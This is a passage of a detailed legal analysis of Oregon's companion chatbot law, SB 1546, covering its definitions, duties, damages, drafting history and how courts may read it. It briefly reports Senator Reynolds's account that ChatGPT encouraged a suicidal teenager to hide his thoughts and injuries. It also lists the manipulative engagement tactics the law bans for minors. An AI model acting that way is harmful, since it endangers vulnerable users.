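# Who counts as an operator and what counts as a companion under Oregon's chatbot law, SB 1546

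## What the law requires and why its definitions matter

Oregon's Senate Bill 1546 regulates companion chatbots, which are AI programs that converse with a person as a friend, confidant or romantic partner would. Governor Tina Kotek signed it on March 31, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. A business that offers such a chatbot to people in Oregon must then disclose that the chatbot is a machine wherever users might mistake it for a person, have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide, and follow additional rules for children. People injured by a breach of these duties can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

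Legislative analyst Nieubuurt wrote in the *SB 1546 B Staff Measure Summary* (2026) that chatbots are generally designed to communicate like a friend or confidant, and that some users, especially children and teenagers, may come to trust them and form relationships with them. He cited an October 2025 survey by Harvard Business Review, Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation. Three in four young adults in the United States had used an AI chatbot in the past month; one in four reported using chatbots as a friend, and one in ten as a romantic partner. These figures cover AI chatbots in general, so they probably include many people who treat an everyday assistant as a friend, as well as users of apps sold for companionship.

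In a radio interview published as *Oregon lawmakers among the first to pass protections for kids using chatbots* (Frost, 2026), Senator Lisa Reynolds, the Portland Democrat and pediatrician who sponsored the bill, traced it to the death by suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT. She said the chatbot encouraged him to keep his thoughts private and hide the marks of earlier attempts. The head of Lines for Life, a suicide-prevention group, brought her a 2025 California law as a model. Her side then traded drafts with TechNet, a lobby group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, until TechNet agreed to stay neutral. Kristin Bride, a campaigner also interviewed, said Raine had started out using ChatGPT for homework. The case Reynolds cited therefore involved a general-purpose assistant, a chatbot sold for many uses, and it is an open question whether the negotiated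 definition covers one.

The legislature passed the bill in just over a month. FastDemocracy's *Relating to artificial intelligence companions* (2026), a log of the bill's progress, shows that it entered the Senate on February 2, 2026, and passed there 26 to 1 on February 19, after a committee amended it. The House amended the suicide protocol and passed the bill 52 to 0 on March 4, and the Senate accepted the change 28 to 0 the next day. Reynolds spoke of two no votes in the interview, but the floor record lists only one. The law is now chapter 85 of Oregon's laws for 2026.

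The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states that year. Oregon's was the second to become law, a week after Washington's (Gluck, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, 2026). By September, twelve states had companion chatbot laws, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

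### From definition to lawsuit

A claim under SB 1546 has four requirements. The system must be an "artificial intelligence companion" (AI companion), and the defendant must be its operator. The operator must have breached a duty in section 1 of the act, and the breach must have injured the person who sues.

The first two steps depend on definitions at the start of the enrolled text of the Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), the final version that both chambers passed. An AI companion is a system that simulates a "sustained, human-like platonic, intimate or romantic relationship" or companionship by remembering the user to personalize and prolong the engagement, asking unprompted questions on emotional topics, and sustaining a dialog on personal matters. The definition excludes software that operates solely for purposes such as customer service, education or business operations;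 some video-game software; and stand-alone voice devices. An operator is a person, which in law includes a company, that controls an AI companion or a companion platform, or makes either available to users in Oregon. A companion platform is the website, app or other mix of software and hardware through which people reach an AI companion.

SB 1546 has no lighter duties for a product that is only somewhat like a companion. Suppose a shopper types a suicidal message to an online store's support chatbot, and the chatbot replies with the returns policy. The store can have breached the act only if the chatbot meets its definition of a companion. If it does, the store needed a suicide protocol before any Oregonian could use the chatbot, and the shopper may have a claim.

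That is why law firms began to warn clients that had never seen themselves as selling companionship. While the bill awaited signature, Baker Botts advised in *Oregon SB 1546 the first chatbot law with real teeth* that "operator" could include a healthcare system with a patient-engagement chatbot, a university with an AI tutor, or a retailer whose support portal follows up on purchases. But each of those chatbots would also have to be an AI companion, and the law excludes customer service, education and similar software from that category. However, the policy-tracking firm MultiState judged in *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* that companion chatbots are hard to separate from customer-service ones under both the Oregon and Washington laws.

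### What an operator must do

If a reasonable person would believe that the AI companion is a human being, the operator must post a clear and conspicuous notice that the output is artificial. For adults, a product that nobody would mistake for a person needs no notice.

An operator may not give Oregon users access to an AI companion without a suicide and self-harm protocol. The protocol must use evidence-based methods to detect suicidal or self-harming thoughts or intent in what the user enters, and must prevent content that encourages either. A user who expresses such thoughts must get a referral to the national 988 crisis line, with contact details and a link. If the operator identifies the user as under 25, the AI companion may instead refer them to a youthline, an accredited service in which young people support their peers. If a user continues to express such thoughts after the referral,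 the operator must draw on "clinical best practices and expertise" in deciding how the AI companion intervenes further. Tobey and colleagues found nothing quite like this last requirement in the other eleven state laws; Hawaii's comes closest, as it refers to evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation.

Operators must publish the details of the protocol on their websites. By December 31 of each year, they must also post a report that repeats those details and gives the number of crisis referrals they made in "the calendar year preceding the report". Under a literal reading, a report posted in December 2027 would count referrals from 2026, before the law required operators to make any.

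A longer list of duties begins once an operator knows, or has grounds to think, that it is dealing with a minor. The act does not define "minor"; the Oregon law firm Miller Nash takes it to mean someone under 18. Nor does it require operators to check ages, whereas Colorado and Georgia, as Tobey and colleagues point out, oblige providers to estimate them. For a user whom the operator has reason to think a minor, the operator must:

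- take reasonable measures to stop the AI companion from passing as human, which includes claims to be sentient, simulated emotional dependence or romantic interest, sexual innuendo, and role-play of romance between adults and minors;
- have the AI companion disclose that its output is artificial, and remind the user at least every three hours of that fact and of the need for a break;
- take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against suggestions that the minor engage in sexual conduct;
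- take reasonable measures against reward schemes that aim to reinforce behavior or prolong use, against displays of loneliness or distress when the user wants to leave, and against material misrepresentations about what the AI companion is or can do.

Published summaries get some of this wrong. For instance, Oregon requires a reminder every three hours, but the trade publication PYMNTS reported that it requires one every hour. Hourly reminders are Washington's rule for minors, according to MultiState.

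### The right to sue

Section 2 of the act creates a private right of action, which lets an injured person sue without waiting for a government agency to act. Reynolds included it because she believed large companies would otherwise not be held to account. "We have to put teeth into these laws," she told Frost's program.

An individual can sue if an operator's violation causes them an "ascertainable" loss of money or property, or some "other injury in fact". The section's word "individual" is broader than "user", the term in several summaries, including Miller Nash's, so a parent could argue that a violation toward a child also injured the parent. The phrase "other injury in fact" could allow claims by people who have lost no money, but a court will have to decide whether distress, or merely having been deceived, is enough. A violation alone does not support a claim, so a user who never received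 the required notice but was not harmed by its absence cannot sue.

A successful plaintiff recovers actual damages or statutory damages of $1,000 for each violation, whichever is greater. The plaintiff can also obtain a court order to stop the violation (an injunction). The court may make the operator pay the plaintiff's attorney fees and costs. The section has no matching provision for an operator that wins.

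The act nowhere defines a "violation", and the size of a claim depends on the answer. Take a 15-year-old whose age the operator knows. Over ten sessions the AI companion sends her four messages per session that simulate romantic interest, and the operator has taken no reasonable measures to prevent them. She proves that the messages harmed her and that her actual damages come to $3,000. If a court compares that total with the total of the statutory damages, she recovers:

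| What counts as one violation | Violations | Statutory damages | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's failure to take reasonable measures | 1 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Each session | 10 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Each message | 40 | $40,000 | $40,000 |

The lowest count can be defended because the duty in this example is to take reasonable measures, and an operator that takes none has arguably failed once, however many messages follow. But the phrase "for each violation" suggests that there can be more than one, and the duty exists to prevent particular statements to a particular child. The right unit may also differ between duties. For the three-hour reminder, the natural unit is each missed reminder, so a minor who chats for seven hours without one has missed two.

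These sums are modest by the technology industry's standards for a single plaintiff, but large in a class action, where one case covers many people. A thousand plaintiffs in the girl's position would recover $10 million if violations were counted by session, or $40 million if they were counted by message. PYMNTS, reporting Baker Botts's analysis, gave an estimate of the same order of magnitude and compared the law to Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which individuals can also enforce in court. Each class member would still have to show an injury.

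### No agency stands behind the law

Oregon's attorney general enforces the state's privacy and consumer-protection statutes but, as Miller Nash notes, has no such role under SB 1546. The law also gives no agency the power to write rules. An earlier draft would have had the Oregon Health Authority publish a summary of operators' yearly reports, according to the Oregon Legislature's *SB 1546 -1 Staff Measure Summary*, but the enrolled text does not include that duty.

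In Colorado, by contrast, the attorney general published proposed rules in August 2026 that Tobey and colleagues think may shape how the state enforces its own chatbot law. SB 1546 gives no Oregon regulator the authority to write such rules or to tell a company whether its product is an AI companion. The company can ask a lawyer, but judges will decide what the definitions mean, one lawsuit at a time, and in most cases after the product has been on the market and someone claims to have been hurt.

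### Where the law stands in December 2026

As of early December 2026, nothing appears to be preventing SB 1546 from taking effect on January 1. The Oregon Legislature's official status page, *Relating to artificial intelligence companions* (2026), lists it as chapter 85. There are no known lawsuits against it or proposals to amend it in the 2027 session. A proposal could still appear, since the deadline for filing bills had not passed as of December 4, according to legislator McLain's bulletin, *My Week at the State Capitol* (2026). McNamara's *Oregon Proposes Expanding Scrutiny of How Insurance Companies and Banks Use AI* (2026) reports that Governor Kotek's recent request to lawmakers on AI concerns insurers and financial institutions.

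Federal law could override the act, but so far none does. The main federal attempts to displace state AI laws have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) stresses that none of the three is a statute. In June, the House passed a child-safety bill that would require parental controls for chatbots but leave stricter state laws in place, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would override state AI laws, but Congress has not enacted it.

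## How the definitions were drafted and how an Oregon court would read them

SB 1546 was introduced in the Senate with a definition of "artificial intelligence companion" broad enough to cover almost any chatbot. Ten days later, it left its first committee with the much narrower definition that is now law. When interpreting a statute, Oregon judges can consider what legislators discarded, so this history may matter in court. The change also explains why several guides to the law describe duties from the discarded version.

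### The introduced bill

The Oregon Legislature's introduced bill defined an AI companion as software, with or without hardware, that can work out from natural-language input how to generate outputs that can do at least one of four things:

- mimic language or social interaction in an adaptive, human-like way that can meet some users' social needs;
- draw on a record of earlier interactions to give an appearance of continuity, or to mimic some features of a social relationship;
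- adapt to new circumstances while keeping up the features of a human personality;
- affect, control or influence a person's behavior, or a physical or virtual environment.

The fourth item made the other three almost redundant. It resembles the general definition of an AI system that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted in 2023. That definition describes a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. California's SB 243, the 2025 companion law that Reynolds received as a model, defines AI in much the same way. So Oregon's first test for a companion was close to a test for any AI that takes instructions in words. A recipe chatbot that persuades someone to buy an ingredient influences a person's behavior, and a voice-controlled thermostat changes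 a physical environment, so either would have been a companion unless an exclusion applied.

The exclusion for voice devices would not have helped the thermostat, because it covered a stand-alone device only if the device performed none of the four actions. A device that performed none of them would hardly have been a companion anyway. The thermostat's maker would have needed a suicide protocol and a notice before every response telling the user that the output was artificial.

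### The February amendment

Senator Reynolds requested a replacement, and the Legislature's drafters produced two versions in two days. The first, known as -1, is dated February 11 in the Oregon Legislature's *Proposed Amendments to Senate Bill 1546* (2026). It dropped the four actions and made the test whether the technology is designed to simulate a sustained relationship through the three behaviors: remembering the user, asking unprompted questions on emotional topics, or sustaining a dialog on personal matters. Because the list used "or", any one of them would have been enough.

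The second version, -2, is the Oregon Legislature's draft of February 12, and it has "and" in the same place. That is the only difference between the two drafts' definitions of a companion, a companion platform and an operator, but it has a large effect. For example, an app's chatbot might play a friendly pen pal that remembers the name of the user's dog and chats for weeks about the user's day, but never raises an emotional topic unless the user does. This pen pal would have been an AI companion under -1, but it is not one under -2 or the law.

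The committee nearly sent the "or" version to the Senate floor. On the morning of February 12, members adopted the -1 amendment 5 to 0 and had begun to move the bill onward when they paused, withdrew the motion and voted to reconsider (Oregon Legislature, 2026, morning log). They met again at 1 p.m., rescinded -1, and then voted 4 to 1 to suspend a rule that an amendment must be posted for an hour before the committee acts on it (Oregon Legislature, 2026, afternoon log). FastDemocracy lists the upload time of the -2 amendment as 12:27 p.m. The committee adopted -2 5 to 0 and sent the amended bill to the Senate 4 to 1, with Senator Diane Linthicum opposed.

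The House changed the suicide protocol but not these definitions. The House committee adopted the amendment and approved the bill in under three minutes, according to the log of its work session (Oregon Legislature, 2026). The definitions in the February amendment match those in the enrolled text word for word.

### What Oregon took from New York

An article on the legal blog network LexBlog described SB 1546 as reportedly modeled on California's law. That fits the introduced bill, whose first two actions resemble California's references to a user's social needs and to a relationship across multiple interactions. But for the definition of a companion that passed, Oregon's drafters evidently drew instead on New York's companion law, article 47 of the state's General Business Law, which took effect on November 5, 2025.

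| Part of the definition | New York, article 47 | Oregon, enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI, generative AI or emotion-recognition algorithms, with a separate definition of the algorithms | The same three technologies, with no separate definitions |
| What it simulates | A sustained human or human-like relationship | A sustained, human-like relationship or companionship |
| Kinds of relationship | Intimate, romantic and platonic interactions and companionship, given as examples | Platonic, intimate or romantic relationships, or companionship, with nothing to suggest that these are only examples |
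| First behavior | Retaining past interactions and preferences to personalize and prolong engagement | The same |
| Second behavior | Asking unprompted, emotion-based questions that go beyond a direct response | Asking unprompted questions that are not direct responses and that "suggest or concern emotional topics" |
| Third behavior | Sustaining a dialog on matters personal to the user | The same |
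| Word that joins the behaviors | "and" | "and" |

The match with New York's list is too close for coincidence, down to the order of the three behaviors and the phrase about facilitating "ongoing engagement". The "or" in -1 may therefore have been a mistake that a drafter made while adapting that list and corrected the next day. It is equally possible that someone wanted the broader test but failed to get it.

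Oregon's definition differs from New York's mostly in small ways, but a lawyer could base an argument on two of the differences. First, New York's law lists kinds of relationship as examples, so a simulated mentor could count there without being a friend or a partner. In Oregon, a plaintiff would have to fit the mentor under "platonic" or "companionship", which may not be hard. Second, New York's law covers a system designed to simulate a relationship, while Oregon's refers to a system that uses AI or algorithms "that are designed" to do so. The plural verb means that the technology inside the system must be designed for that purpose. Baker Botts, quoting the definition for clients, replaced "are" with "is" in brackets, which restores New York's meaning. Whether a court should read the definition that way matters most when one company trains a model for general use and another builds a companion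 on it.

Oregon did not adopt New York's exclusions, one of which covers systems primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical assistance. Oregon's nearest equivalent to that exclusion is harder to satisfy because it requires software to operate "solely" for its listed purposes.

### What Oregon took from California

The exclusions come largely from California's SB 243, and those in the introduced bill were already close to the final law's. Gluck compared the California and Oregon laws. Adding the introduced bill to that comparison shows when each difference arose.

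| Provision | California, SB 243 | Oregon, introduced bill | Oregon, enrolled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work software | A bot used only for customer service, business operations, productivity and analysis of source information, internal research or technical assistance | Much the same purposes, but the software must operate "solely" for them; being able to converse does not matter | Adds customer support, patient or resident care in a facility, financial services, and education, which appears twice |
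| Video games | A bot that can discuss only the game, and not mental health, self-harm, sexual conduct or other unrelated topics | Software limited to the game's features that does not respond on such topics | Unchanged |
| Voice devices | A stand-alone speaker and voice assistant that neither sustains a relationship nor tends to elicit emotional responses | A stand-alone speaker with voice commands, or a voice assistant, that performs none of the four actions | The condition about the four actions is gone, and nothing replaces it |
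| Operator | A person who makes a companion platform available to a user in the state | A person that "operates" a companion or platform, or makes one available | "Operates" becomes "controls" |

All of the changes in the last column came in the -1 amendment, a day before "or" became "and". The additions to the work-software exclusion name the fields of hospitals, care homes, schools and banks, which could otherwise have worried about the law. With its condition dropped, the voice-device exclusion applies, on its face, even to a speaker that behaves like a friend. The word "controls" may cover a business that has power over a companion without running it day to day. Washington's law, passed the same winter, also uses "controls", and Gluck thought the word might slightly widen the scope of both laws compared with California's.

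### Who asked for the changes

The amendments list only Reynolds as the requester. The hearing logs list who spoke and for how long, and refer readers to the audio recordings for what was said. The written record therefore supports some inferences about who wanted what, but the inferences about the definitions are weak.

TechNet is the most obvious candidate, since Reynolds has described trading drafts with it. Rose Feliciano of TechNet spoke last of nine witnesses at the public hearing on February 5, for about two minutes, according to the Oregon Legislature's log (2026). The testimony list on FastDemocracy has no written submission from the group. In Jefferson Public Radio's *Oregon looks to regulate AI chatbots* (2026), Feliciano said she was working with a coalition of companies toward "clear definitions and clear requirements on notifications and guardrails". The same report says that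 TechNet had objected to notices more frequent than other states require, and that the bill had since been amended to match those states. That amendment answered TechNet's complaint about notices, but on the definitions these sources record only a general wish for clarity, which either "or" or "and" would satisfy.

Dwight Holton, who runs the suicide-prevention group Lines for Life, spoke just before the committee adopted the -2 amendment. That amendment also added two things in his field, a link to the national 988 crisis line and a requirement to follow clinical expertise, so he may have had nothing to do with the change to "and".

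Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, addressed the committee at its first meeting on the bill, on February 3, according to the Oregon Legislature (2026) log. Jaisimha's *Chatbot Companions* (2026), the slides he presented, says that a companion can be a chatbot marketed as one or the "Companion Features of general purpose Chatbots". That is the clearest statement in the written record that someone wanted assistants like ChatGPT covered. But he was addressing the introduced bill, which would have covered them easily, and the committee adopted a different definition nine days later. He spoke again on the morning of February 12, while the -1 amendment was under consideration.

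Nobody seems to have opposed the bill in writing. FastDemocracy's list shows only supportive and neutral testimony, and Willamette Week's *New Guardrails for AI Companions Could Be Coming to Oregon* (2026) reported on February 24 that no one had filed testimony against it. The official explanation of the amendment, in Hart's (2026) *SB 1546 A Staff Measure Summary*, is only that it "replaces Section 1 of the measure". Her list of issues discussed includes adolescent brain development and referral to care, but not the scope of the definitions. She named New York among the states that had acted on chatbots and mental health, but her link leads to a different New York bill, not article 47.

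### How Oregon courts read a statute

Oregon courts interpret statutes using a method that the state Supreme Court set out in *PGE v. Bureau of Labor and Industries* (1993). A judge begins with the statute's text and its context, which includes the rest of the act and related laws. Ordinary words get their ordinary meaning, which judges often look up in a dictionary. Under the 1993 decision, a judge turned to legislative history only if the text was still ambiguous, and to general maxims of interpretation last.

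The Legislature loosened the second step in 2001 by amending ORS 174.020, which tells courts to pursue the legislature's intention, to let parties offer legislative history. In *State v. Gaines* (2009), the Supreme Court held that judges should consider useful history even when the text looks clear, and may give it whatever weight they think it deserves. The text still comes first, and it is difficult for a party to overcome plain words with committee history.

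A related statute, ORS 174.010, forbids judges to add words that the legislature left out of a law or to ignore words that it put in. If a law has several provisions, judges should give effect to all of them where they can.

The definition joins the three behaviors with "and", which ordinarily means that a system must be designed to use all three. Courts occasionally read "and" as "or" when the context demands it, and a plaintiff suing over a chatbot that shows only two of the behaviors might ask for that reading. The legislative history is strong evidence against it, because the committee adopted a version with "or", withdrew it within hours and adopted one with "and". It matters little whether the "or" was a mistake or a deliberate choice, since in either case the committee ended up with the wording it intended.

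A chatbot can be a companion even if every user knows it is a machine, because the statute's context suggests that simulating a "human-like" relationship does not require deception. Section 1(2) requires a notice only if a reasonable person would take the companion for a human being. If every companion had to be able to fool people, that condition would have no effect, and ORS 174.010 tells a judge to prefer a reading that gives it one.

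The introduced bill would be useful to a defendant because its test was based on what software can do, while the law's test is based on what the technology is "designed to simulate". A company whose chatbot drifted into acting as a girl's confidant could argue that legislators replaced a capability test with a design test. That argument seems right, but it leaves open what proves design, which could be the company's stated purpose, its marketing, or the way it trained the system to behave. It also does not help the company if its own documents show that it wanted users to feel befriended.

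ORS 174.010 applies more clearly to the dropped condition on voice devices. California's version was available as a model, and the introduced bill had its own, but the final text has none. Even a judge who thought a child had formed a friendship with a smart speaker would have trouble reading a condition back into the law.

The drafting gives reason not to rely too heavily on every word. The work-software exclusion lists "education" and then, as the next item, "financial services or education". This repetition first appears in the -1 amendment and stayed in through two committees, both chambers and the governor's signature. The second "education" adds nothing on any reading, so it looks like a mistake, and an odd verb elsewhere in the text may be one too.

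A judge would also give some parts of the legislative history more weight than others. Successive drafts are good evidence, because the members voted on one and discarded another. Jaisimha's slides are weaker evidence, because they show what the committee heard rather than what it decided. Reynolds's radio interview came after the bill had passed, and Oregon courts give little weight to what legislators say about a law once they have voted. FastDemocracy lists letters that Reynolds and Representative April Dobson wrote to their colleagues before the floor votes. These are more promising, since members had them when they voted.

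### Rulings from New York and California

When Oregon copies a law from another state, its courts assume that the Legislature also adopted any interpretation that the other state's highest court had already given. The Oregon Supreme Court stated this rule in *Jones v. General Motors* (1997). The rule offers little help with SB 1546 because neither New York's nor California's highest court is known to have interpreted the wording Oregon borrowed. New York's law had been in force for less than five months, and California's for three months, when Governor Kotek signed Oregon's.

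A later California or New York ruling on the wording Oregon borrowed would not bind an Oregon judge, but could persuade one. Such a ruling is more likely to come from California, where individuals can sue under SB 243, than from New York, where only the attorney general can enforce article 47. Private lawsuits in California may test the wording behind the exclusions, but the wording behind the three behaviors will get to court only if New York's attorney general brings a case and the company contests it. Wherever Oregon changed the borrowed text, a judge would first have to decide whether the other state's ruling still applies.

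### Who has to prove an exclusion

SB 1546 does not specify whether the injured person must prove that no exclusion covers the chatbot or the operator must prove that one does. Under ORS 40.105, the general rule in Oregon's evidence code, each party must prove the facts essential to its own claim or defense. The difficulty is deciding whether an exclusion is part of the injured person's claim or the operator's defense.

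The layout of the act supports the operator's argument that the plaintiff must rule out any exclusion the evidence raises. The exclusions are part of the definition of an AI companion, which states what the term "does not include". The plaintiff must prove that the product is an AI companion, and excluded software is not one.

The plaintiff can answer that the three behaviors set a rule and the exclusions, in a separate subparagraph, make exceptions to it. Courts commonly put the burden of proof on the party that claims an exception, as the United States Supreme Court did for a federal trade statute in *FTC v. Morton Salt* (1948). This is also practical, because the operator knows what its software does for all its customers, while the plaintiff knows only her own conversations and would have to prove a negative about the rest.

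Who carries the burden of proof could decide a close case. Suppose a student sues the maker of a tutoring app that meets the main definition, and the maker argues that the app operates solely for education. The student has transcripts in which the app asked about her loneliness, and the maker has evidence that it designed those questions to keep students from dropping out. If the judge finds the evidence evenly balanced, the side that carries the burden loses.

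The plaintiff's argument seems somewhat stronger when applied to the exclusion of work software, because whether software meets the word "solely" depends heavily on facts the operator holds. No court has ruled on the question. A cautious operator would plead the exclusion as a defense and gather its evidence early, and a cautious plaintiff would seek the operator's design documents without waiting to learn who has the burden.

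### Summaries that describe the wrong bill

Anyone reading about SB 1546 should check which version a summary describes. Three duties from the introduced bill keep turning up as though they were law:

| Subject | Introduced bill | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders to minors | At least every hour | At least every three hours |
| A user who expresses suicidal thoughts | The operator's protocol must interrupt the conversation immediately | The companion must refer the user to a crisis line, then intervene further, following clinical best practices, if the thoughts continue |
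| Yearly report | Goes to the Oregon Health Authority | Goes on a public website |

Baker Botts gets all three wrong. In its post, the firm cites the enrolled text of March 5 and quotes the final definition of a companion, including the "and", but lists the duties from the introduced bill. It calls mandatory interruption "unique to Oregon" and advises companies to confirm that their vendors' systems can do it. The law does not require interruption in every case. It could form part of an operator's further intervention, since a clinician might well recommend breaking off some conversations. A company that followed the post could spend money on interruption and overlook the clinical planning that the law requires, which the post does not mention.

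Other sources have repeated the errors. JD Supra's *Oregon SB 1546* republished the post, including its reference to the Health Authority, and AI Law Wiki's *Oregon SB 1546 AI Companion Law 2026* cites Baker Botts for the hourly reminders, although it correctly says the yearly reports go online. Jefferson Public Radio was still describing immediate interruption on February 16, four days after the committee had removed it. The Oregon Legislature's staff summary of -1 still described a ban on content that "could cause" suicidal thoughts, although the draft had already narrowed this to content that encourages them.

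Gluck worked from the right text, but her overview lists only California and Washington as providing statutory damages and omits Oregon's $1,000 per violation. The Baker Botts post seems to rely on a different text, since it cites sections 4 and 6 of the act, which has only two sections.

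## What makes a system a companion

Under the enrolled text, a chatbot is an AI companion only if it uses the named technology, meets a design requirement, and simulates a relationship through all three listed behaviors. Law firms that warn banks and retailers about SB 1546 tend to concentrate on the three behaviors and pass over the design requirement, the part an ordinary business chatbot is least likely to meet.

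### The technology

The system must use "artificial intelligence, generative artificial intelligence or algorithms that recognize emotion from input". SB 1546 does not define any of these terms. A language model, the program trained on large amounts of text that generates a chatbot's replies, is AI in any ordinary sense, so whether a chatbot counts as a companion will rarely depend on this requirement.

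The doubtful cases are older products, such as a program that follows a fixed script and picks a sympathetic reply from a list when the user types "lonely". People could reasonably disagree about whether the script is AI, but the step that links "lonely" to a mood is arguably an algorithm that recognizes emotion. That argument would fail in New York, where the New York State Senate's *§ 1700. Definitions* (2025) requires such algorithms to be AI themselves.

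### What the word "designed" describes

The words "and that are designed to simulate" a relationship follow the three technologies. Because the verb is plural, the clause literally describes the technologies rather than the system.

In the most direct grammatical reading, the parallel clauses "that recognize emotion from input" and "that are designed to simulate" both describe only "algorithms", the word they follow. The law would then cover any system that uses AI, any system that uses generative AI, and any system whose emotion-recognizing algorithms are meant to simulate a relationship. A navigation app that uses AI to predict traffic would be a companion, and its maker would need a suicide protocol before making it available in Oregon. The committee's switch from "or" to "and" would also have made no difference to any chatbot that runs on AI, since the three behaviors would limit only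 the products that read emotions.

If the clause describes all three technologies, the result is less extreme but still odd, because whether an app counts as a companion could depend on who trained its model. A company can build a romantic-partner app on a language model that another company trained for general use. The app's maker could argue that the app is not a companion because the model's developer designed the model to answer all kinds of questions and only the surrounding app has a romantic purpose. A plaintiff could reply that the app's AI includes the instructions and memory its maker added.

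The three behaviors make sense only as behaviors of a whole system. An algorithm that detects sadness in a message does not ask questions. A language model usually relies on the app to store a record of earlier sessions in a database and feed the relevant parts back to it.

Oregon judges have some freedom to read the clause sensibly. Under the rule of the last antecedent, a qualifying phrase describes only the words just before it, unless the statute shows that the legislature intended otherwise. The Oregon Supreme Court found such an intention in *Baker v. City of Lakeside* (2007), which involved a statute on suing public bodies. The rest of the provision dealt only with time limits, so the court applied the disputed phrase to two items instead of one. In *City of Portland v. Kessler* (2024), the Oregon Court of Appeals called the rule "only a textual aid" that yields to context and common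 sense, and applied the phrase "contained in personnel records" to a whole list of employees' personal details.

Reading SB 1546 this way goes slightly further than either decision. Both courts applied a phrase across the items in a list, but here a judge would have to apply it to "system", which comes before the list, and treat "are" as a mistake for "is". An operator could object that judges may not rewrite statutes, but the mistake is easy to explain. New York's text has only the word "designed", and Oregon's drafters had to add a verb. The Oregon Legislature's printed version of the February amendment already has "are", and nobody corrected it afterward. A court would probably read the requirement as applying to the system, as Baker Botts does, and so does the rest of this section.

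### What the system must simulate

The system must simulate a "sustained, human-like platonic, intimate or romantic relationship or companionship". "Sustained" excludes a museum guide that banters with a visitor for five minutes. "Human-like" probably excludes a virtual cat that only purrs, although a plaintiff could argue that the adjective describes "relationship" and not "companionship". The cat would fall outside the definition anyway because it asks no questions. A cartoon dog counts as human-like if it talks over the user's day as a friend would.

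"Platonic" is the word in the definition most open to interpretation. It ordinarily implies closeness, and the words around it ("intimate", "romantic" and "companionship") support that meaning. In a looser sense, every relationship without sex or romance is platonic, including a customer's with a bank teller, but people do not normally describe a bank teller as a platonic companion.

### What counts as design

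The maker's purpose, the product's features and its marketing can all help show what a system is designed to be, and they can conflict. Suppose a company sells a journaling app and never mentions friendship in its advertising. The app has a character who greets users by name, recalls their troubles and asks how they feel, and the company's internal plans say that users should come to regard her as their best friend. The features and plans suggest that the app is designed as a companion, even though the advertising suggests a notebook.

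SB 1546 does not mention marketing. Advertising that promises a girlfriend is good evidence of what the maker built, but advertising alone does not make a product a companion in Oregon. New York's similar law also has no marketing test in its definition of a companion, although the law firm Fenwick's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* describes the law as covering systems "marketed as" companions. The GUARD Act, a proposed federal bill, does include such a test, covering systems designed or marketed to simulate companionship, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026).

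The U.S. Supreme Court interpreted the word "designed" in a drug-paraphernalia case, and its approach would suit chatbots well. An Illinois village required a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982), the Court tied "designed" to an item's objective features and treated marketing separately. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* quotes Justice Thurgood Marshall's explanation that the word concerned "the design of the manufacturer, not the intent of the retailer or customer". An ordinary pipe did not qualify as designed for drug use, even though someone could smoke cannabis in it. The case was about whether the ordinance was too vague, so it does not control how Oregon judges read SB 1546.

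Oregon's gun laws contain a closer match in wording. The state once defined a firearm as a weapon both "designed to expel a projectile by the action of powder" and "readily capable of use as a weapon". In *State v. Briney* (2008), the defendant had carried a loaded pistol with a broken firing pin. Everyone agreed that the pistol met the design requirement, but the Oregon Supreme Court ruled that he had not carried a concealed firearm, because nobody could have made the pistol fire promptly. The current definition, in Oregon Revised Statutes 166.210, keeps the design requirement but not the capability requirement.

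*Briney* illustrates that a thing can be designed to do something it currently cannot do, though the case is not a precedent on the word "designed" because the court did not have to interpret it. By the same logic, a companion app is still a companion when one user switches off its memory or a server fault erases that memory.

The most workable reading is that a system's features determine whether it is a companion, and that evidence of purpose helps to explain features that could serve more than one end. If a product's features had no plausible function other than friendship, the company could not avoid the law by denying any interest in it. A parcel-tracking chatbot would not become a companion because of one company email about befriending customers.

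Lawmakers would have had little reason to list three behaviors if they had thought every chatbot met the requirement. A plaintiff might argue for a broader reading by citing the Oregon Legislature's staff summary, which mentions chatbots designed to communicate like a friend. That remark could suggest that lawmakers thought nearly all chatbots qualified, but a friendly manner is much less than a sustained relationship.

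### The word "by"

Under the definition, the system must simulate the relationship "by" means of the three behaviors. The word "by" matters in two ways.

First, the system must use the behaviors to simulate a relationship. A pharmacy chatbot may store a customer's prescriptions, ask whether a new drug is affecting her mood, and discuss her health over several weeks. Each of these resembles one of the behaviors, but the pharmacy uses them to manage her medication, not to give her the impression of a friend. Second, the definition does not cover a system that simulates a relationship by other means, such as an app that would simulate a lover with only a seductive voice and a flattering script.

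### Capability, behavior and design

The Future of Privacy Forum calls the chatbot definitions in California's SB 243 and Washington's law "capability-based" because they cover systems that can sustain a human-like relationship. Its *The Rest of the West* (2026) calls Oregon's definition "behavior-based" because a system must actually exhibit the defining behaviors. The group concludes that Oregon's law is narrower than the other two but could still cover tools that nobody designed or marketed as companions.

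The label reflects a real difference from California, but it leaves out Oregon's requirement that the system be designed to simulate a relationship by remembering, asking and chatting in the listed ways. Under the group's own classification, this requirement places Oregon partly among the "intent-based" definitions, along with the GUARD Act.

Three hypothetical products show where the tests diverge, leaving the exclusions aside:

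| Product | Capability test | Test of behavior alone | Oregon's test of designed behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
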